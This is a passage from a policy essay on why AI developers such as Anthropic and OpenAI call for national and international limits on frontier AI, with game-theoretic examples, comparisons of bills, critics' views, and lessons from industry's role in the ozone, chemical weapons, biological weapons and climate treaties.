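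In December, Amodei said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted it would last. He preferred measures such as national regulation and chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*.

### Why a company might want a limit

The simplest explanation is that these executives believe what they say about the danger. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. But a company that wants to slow down may be unable to do so alone.

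Suppose two American developers each gain 4 if both work at full speed, after allowing for the risk of a disaster. If both slow down, the risk falls and each gains 6. If only one slows down, it gains 1 and its competitor gains 8. Each does better at full speed whatever the other does, so both end up with 4. A law that made both slow down would give each 6.

The American developers might not support the law if they also compete with a Chinese developer that it does not bind. If each loses 3 to the Chinese developer while slowing down, the law leaves each with 3, which is less than the 4 they would each have without the law. They would then oppose the law and support only an agreement that included China. If each loses only 1, the law leaves each with 5, and they would support the law without waiting for China.

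Amodei's position resembles the second case. He thinks American developers can keep their lead under coordinated pacing, and he wants export controls to protect it. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he worried that if the United States and China were level, both would have strong reasons to keep going and almost nothing to stop them.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. His group's model predicts that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers did not slow down, this delay could use up at least half of a seven-month lead. Ordinary safety laws would burden developers much less. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The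 Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) estimates that they would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training.

A limit can also hurt competitors more than the company that asks for it. If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 40 per cent. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A crackdown would mainly hurt developers that are trying to catch up, though Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on models that anyone can download.

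A company may also ask for limits because it hopes for legal protection. A court might treat compliance with an official standard as evidence of reasonable care, and a moderate national law could replace stricter state laws. A company that expects strict rules anyway may prefer to help write them.

The economist Bruce Yandle described this mixture of motives as an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close. Such an alliance can win a rule that neither group could win alone. But the two groups want different details in the rule, since only the Baptists would want the police to pursue illegal sellers too.

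A developer's position on the details of an AI law can also indicate its motives. A developer that cares mainly about safety should accept a strong government power to block its models and liability for the harm they cause. One that cares mainly about profit would prefer a weak blocking power, protection from lawsuits and costs that fall hardest on small competitors. Most developers probably have both motives.

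### Public statements compared with bills and conduct

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Amodei's public outline six weeks later was stricter on three points.

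| Issue | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need no licence | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models |
| Power to block a model | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Government can block an "unacceptable risk" through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides some | States can go further in most areas |

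Amodei also wrote that obeying the law should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on this and on state laws. Amodei's outline therefore leaves out two of the benefits that one would expect a self-interested company to want.

The criticism may have changed Anthropic's position. The company had already said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Anthropic may instead have been responding to the Democrats winning both houses of Congress between the two documents, which made a strict law more realistic. In that case, it may prefer the November outline but be willing to settle for the October draft. A government that relied on the outline alone could overestimate how hard the company would fight for a strict agreement.

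OpenAI's positions have varied more. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047 and lobbied against later state legislation. The thresholds that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 could amount to the kind of approval requirement Altman had rejected, depending on who judges the safeguards. Brockman is also among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network that campaigns for light regulation.

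Altman may have sincerely changed his mind. He described the July incident as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training afterward. Support for a specific bill that gave the government power over OpenAI's releases would be better evidence of this than another memo.

Anthropic has also taken some steps alone. It began working with embedded evaluators, delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, and said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland's group estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The 14-day wait would postpone them by about two to four weeks if Anthropic kept it up.

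One would expect the gap between 14 days voluntarily and 60 to 90 days by law if the company can accept more restraint when its competitors are bound too. But a company that wanted a reputation for caution without giving up much might behave the same way.

### The critics and their opponents

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb its fixed costs but that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which drew attention to AI risks, was "orchestrated".

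An exemption for small companies would address much of the objection about costs. California's SB 53 imposes some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A $20 million cost would be less than 4 per cent of such a company's revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and strip of safeguards. A law that exempted those models would be fairer to start-ups but would leave some of the danger unaddressed.

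Others object to developers coordinating with each other. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article in The Patriot Post, warned that suspending antitrust law would let developers "form a cartel". Limits set by a government would avoid this problem, because companies would not have to agree on them with each other. But while companies ask governments to act, some legislators want the companies to act first. On 4 September, the legislators who wrote three state AI safety laws asked developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

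On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. These signers would disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

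In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter summarising the article, he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejected Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because supervisors can rely on government penalties.

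The example of the two developers partly explains why a company that asks to be stopped does not stop on its own, because a developer that slows down alone gains only 1 while the other carries on. Amodei's November call for legislation also partly answers Karpf's point about penalties. But neither reply shows that Anthropic has slowed down as much as it could alone. A company may be right that everyone needs a limit and still take too many risks while none exists.

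Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland would pause AI research and development now, then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations process on verification, because risks on the scale Amodei describes would not stop at the borders of a group of democracies.

### Whether governments have changed position

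The White House responded to the September calls with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but had not done so by early December.

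Amodei welcomed the dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to hold in September, but his essay probably did not lead to it, since he published it less than two weeks before the summit. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged both governments to use the talks to explore pacing. The measures the White House announced did not include a limit on development.

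Proposals in Congress have moved closer to what the developers requested. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is closest to Amodei's outline because it would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None had become law by 4 December. Lawmakers may have been responding to the summer's incidents or to voters as much as to Amodei.

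Britain's government has asked for a global pact, and Hassabis's endorsement gives the proposal the backing of the country's best-known AI developer. The public record shows that Hassabis endorsed Burnham's proposal, but not that he prompted it. Amodei called for a limit in September, but China's government gave no sign of accepting one, and Parekh summed up the first reaction in both Washington and Beijing as a "pass".

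The developers may also be losing influence as they speak more often. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. Officials who distrust them may discount even accurate warnings.

### Agreements that become easier, and those that do not

Developers' calls for international limits are most useful for agreements among democracies on outside evaluators, incident reports and waiting periods. A negotiator who proposes such an agreement can now quote developers who support it, which could lower officials' estimates of what a limit would cost. In the earlier example of a training limit, a government with w = 1 accepted a strictness of up to 6, while its counterpart insisted on 7. If developers convinced officials that the limit would cost 3s instead of 4s, the government would accept 7 and a deal would become possible.

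*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement that would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict some research. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would still let companies train ever larger models, and he considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Barnett argues that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that verification if other governments trusted them, but the companies have not asked for Chinese inspectors.

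Amodei's position could even narrow the range of deals exchanging chips for safety tests that the United States would accept. He supports the three chip bills in the defence package, which would make it harder to offer China advanced chips. He can reply that a larger lead would let the United States slow down without being overtaken, but China may see little reason to accept a limit that keeps it behind.

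A company that helps a government approve an agreement may later press to end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that organisations with an economic stake would try to satisfy any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not the danger had passed. If the agreement had a fixed end date, developers could prepare to speed up development on that day and lobby governments not to renew the agreement. The paper recommends that a new organisation use an initial fixed period to work out when development could safely resume. Developers would then have reason to lobby that organisation too.

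## What industry did in earlier treaties on ozone, weapons and climate

The American chemical company DuPont asked governments for an international limit on its own product, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), in September 1986, long before AI developers made similar requests. It had resisted rules on CFCs for more than a decade. Companies also took sides in later negotiations over chemical weapons, biological weapons and climate change, and the outcomes of all four negotiations, including the one on CFCs, are known.

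### Ozone

CFCs were safe, inexpensive chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects the earth from ultraviolet light. An executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative", according to Sunstein (2007) in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. The United States banned most CFC spray cans anyway in 1978. European governments did not, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air*.

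In its 1986 statement, DuPont still saw no immediate danger, but it supported a treaty to limit worldwide emissions. It estimated that alternatives could be on sale in about five years if companies had an incentive to make them. A year later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

Substitutes made DuPont's change of position profitable. CFCs earned low margins and brought in only 2 per cent of the company's sales, according to Smith (1998). The alternatives would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them, but customers would not switch while they could still buy CFCs, so a treaty would create the market. Customers could afford the higher price. If CFCs made up 1 per cent of a refrigerator's price, a replacement at five times the cost would add only 4 per cent.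 But substitutes cannot explain when DuPont changed its position, because the company had identified several by the late 1970s and then stopped funding the research.

The evidence changed in 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers did not establish that chlorine caused the hole until after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont's own scientists were concerned for a different reason, having calculated in June 1986 that the growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested.

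The ozone hole also made strict American rules more likely. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed wider controls in 1980, and DuPont had helped to found an industry alliance to fight them. The prospect of such controls faded under President Reagan, but in 1986 a DuPont manager and the alliance's director both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont had already lost sales under one unilateral ban, so it preferred a treaty that would also bind its competitors over a faster phase-out in the United States alone. The most convincing explanation is that DuPont gave in both because it no longer expected to defeat domestic rules after the ozone hole was discovered and because it could profit from substitutes.

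It is less clear how much DuPont changed the American position. The US government had sought international controls since 1983, over industry's objections. Sunstein argues that the government was following the national interest. The EPA estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had taken part, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) credits a network of scientists and officials with influencing both the government and DuPont.

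Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes for CFCs themselves, as Falkner (2005) points out in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, so they relied on companies to tell them what was feasible. DuPont's estimate that substitutes could be ready in five years made deep cuts easier to defend, although the company had wanted only a cap. Britain offers clearer evidence of a company's influence. Its government resisted deep cuts while its main CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, opposed them. By 1990 the company saw a market in substitutes, and the European Community wanted to eliminate CFCs entirely.

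DuPont could not control what followed. In 1990 Congress taxed windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Some ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so the convention lets inspectors into commercial plants. The American chemical industry was closely involved in the negotiations to protect its interests, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*. Its trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, then campaigned for ratification.

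The chemical weapons ban left companies free to sell their ordinary products, and most would have little extra work. In *Industry, business support CWC*, the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention estimated that the treaty would cover fewer than 2,000 American companies. It expected more than 90 per cent of them to do little more than fill in a two-page form each year, and said about 140 would probably face routine inspections. The working group was campaigning for the treaty, so it had a motive to make the burden look light.

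Staying out of the convention would have cost the industry more. The convention restricts chemical trade with non-members, and *Industry strongly supports CWC* explains that this penalty, meant for rogue states, would have fallen on American companies. The association estimated that the restrictions would put $500 million to $600 million of trade at risk each year. That was about 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in exports, but companies would have gained little in return.

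The US government had already signed the convention in January 1993, so the chemical industry needed only to help it through the Senate. Senators approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before the convention took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. That was seven more votes than the required two-thirds majority.

A leader of a chemical industry association said senators were surprised to hear the industry support the Chemical Weapons Convention (Remillard 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*). The industry's support weakened one of the opponents' main arguments, that the treaty would burden business. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* made that argument and suggested that the association hoped to sell more chemicals to countries such as Iran.

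Politicians also helped to win the vote. Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force* credits the support of the Republicans George Bush and Robert Dole, and President Clinton's promise to withdraw from the treaty if the spread of chemical weapons threatened American security. The industry probably widened the American win-set to include a treaty with plant inspections, but nobody can show that it supplied the deciding votes.

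### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains no system for checking compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add one. Countries would declare sites capable of making biological weapons, and inspectors could investigate suspected violations and make other visits. The American drug industry accepted declarations and investigations in principle but feared that inspectors might expose trade secrets or damage the reputation of an innocent company.

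On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol. He argued that it would not help countries verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). The United States also rejected further efforts to negotiate such an agreement (Rissanen, 2001, *United States Rejects Protocol*), and the talks collapsed.

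The statement repeated the drug companies' main concern, but this is weak evidence that the companies caused the rejection. They had also raised it in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration kept negotiating, so the change of president in January 2001 better explains the timing. European countries and Japan, which also have large drug companies, supported the draft and its safeguards, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *A Costly US Mistake on Germ Weapons*. The institute suspected that Washington wanted to avoid embarrassing questions about its own biological research.

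Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for. According to an opening statement at a U.S. House hearing, the same microbe and equipment can make a vaccine one day and a weapon the next. The companies probably made intrusive visits harder for the government to accept, but their stated concerns do not explain why it refused all further talks.

### Climate

The National Association of Manufacturers founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. Its members included electricity, coal, oil and car companies, many of which depended on fossil fuels and had no substitute ready to sell. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) finds that the coalition relied on three arguments: the science was uncertain, cutting emissions would be expensive, and developing countries should accept limits too. In December 1995 the coalition's own scientists told it that virtually all the sceptics' scientific arguments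 were false, but it continued to call the science too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts.

The coalition urged the Senate to approve the 1992 climate convention, which set no binding limits on emissions. When the Clinton administration began to support binding limits, the coalition turned to Congress. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from new limits. The resolution had no legal force, but the administration would need the Senate's approval to ratify a treaty.

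That December, American negotiators nevertheless accepted the Kyoto Protocol, which required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level and set no limits for developing countries. Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Two-level theory predicts that negotiators will seek a deal their legislature can approve. In *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*, Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010) investigate why the American negotiators did not.

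Researchers disagree about how much the coalition mattered. Its chief executive at the time said it met members of Congress every week, and it worked with Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel to gather votes. Brulle concludes that this work contributed to the result. Government talking points from 2001, addressed to the coalition, state that Bush rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you", though officials may say such things to flatter an ally. An industry advertising campaign against the treaty cost $13 million, but it began two months after the Senate vote, so it cannot have influenced that vote.

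Sunstein gives more weight to national costs. One influential study put the likely cost of Kyoto at $325 billion for the United States and $217 billion for the world. The world total was lower because countries such as Russia would profit from selling emission permits. Senators also had to consider their voters. Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal-mining state, and the mineworkers' union was among the sponsors listed in the Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads*. A senator who wanted a climate treaty could still vote for a resolution calling for China and India to take part.

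These explanations overlap, because the coalition tried to shape beliefs about costs. A study it commissioned in 1998 put the cost at $2,700 a year per household, a figure Sunstein considers greatly inflated. An early Clinton administration analysis had expected family energy bills to rise by $70 to $110 a year. One person who helped write the coalition's studies later admitted that they had deliberately not examined the full cost of failing to act. The coalition probably strengthened opposition that would have existed without it, and the 95–0 vote was not close.

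### Five conditions and how they apply to AI

| Condition | Ozone | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies could still sell a profitable product | Yes, substitutes | Yes | Yes | Not for many members |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade restrictions | Trade restrictions | Not a major issue | None |
| Threat of strict domestic rules | Strong by 1986 | Not a major issue | Not a major issue | Weak |
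| Protection of secrets | Not a major issue | Industry accepted the inspections | Industry feared exposure | Not a major issue |
| Division within industry | DuPont moved first | Large companies in favour, some small ones worried | Not a major issue | BP left in 1996, others later |
| Main industry position | Support from 1986 | Support | Partial opposition | Opposition to binding limits |

Four cases are too few to measure the effect of each condition, but comparing some pairs is still useful. Chemical and drug companies could both keep selling their products and differed mainly over penalties and secrets. CFC producers had substitutes and faced strict domestic rules, but many of the coalition's members had neither.

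Developers can keep selling models under a rule on safety tests or incident reports, much as chemical companies could keep selling chemicals. A limit on training resembles climate treaties more closely because it restricts the main product. DuPont could give up CFCs at little cost, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models for most of their revenue. Chipmakers are closer to DuPont's position, because one with a reliable way to track its chips could profit from a treaty that required tracking.

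An AI agreement could penalise non-members by denying them chips or access to markets. This would put less pressure on American companies than the chemical weapons treaty did, because the seventy-four countries that ratified that treaty before the United States could buy chemicals elsewhere. Countries that shut out American AI would lose many of the best models. The EU's market is large enough that losing access to it would be costly for developers, but the EU would have to be willing to go without their products.

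The threat of domestic AI rules is growing, with state laws in force and several bills before Congress. DuPont's history suggests that AI developers will welcome a treaty once they expect strict American rules and fear losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1980, though, DuPont responded to a similar threat by organising opposition, because it still had a chance of winning. The AI companies and investors who fund campaigns for light regulation may also think they can win. A disaster could change that, but outsiders may find an AI incident harder to study than the ozone hole, which independent scientists could measure, because much of the evidence belongs to the company responsible.

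AI resembles the biological case more than the chemical one when it comes to secrets. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product, while someone who learns a chemical plant's secrets still has to build a plant. Inspectors can test a model's behaviour without holding its weights, which should make some inspections easier to accept. But governments have secrets too, and a government whose armed forces use the same models may refuse foreign inspectors even if its companies would admit them.

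Splits within industry helped negotiators most when the company that broke away had technical knowledge. DuPont could say how soon CFC substitutes would be ready. BP left the climate coalition nine months before the Byrd–Hagel vote, but no senator voted against the resolution. The AI developers now asking for limits would therefore help negotiators more by demonstrating a working inspection method than by signing another statement.

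The comparison between ozone and AI is weakest on rivalry between states. No government treated CFCs as a source of military power, and by the EPA's figures the United States would have gained from cutting them even if no other country did. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, and the benefit of slowing its development depends heavily on whether China does so too. A training limit that exempted China would probably face the objection that senators raised to Kyoto, even if every American developer supported it.
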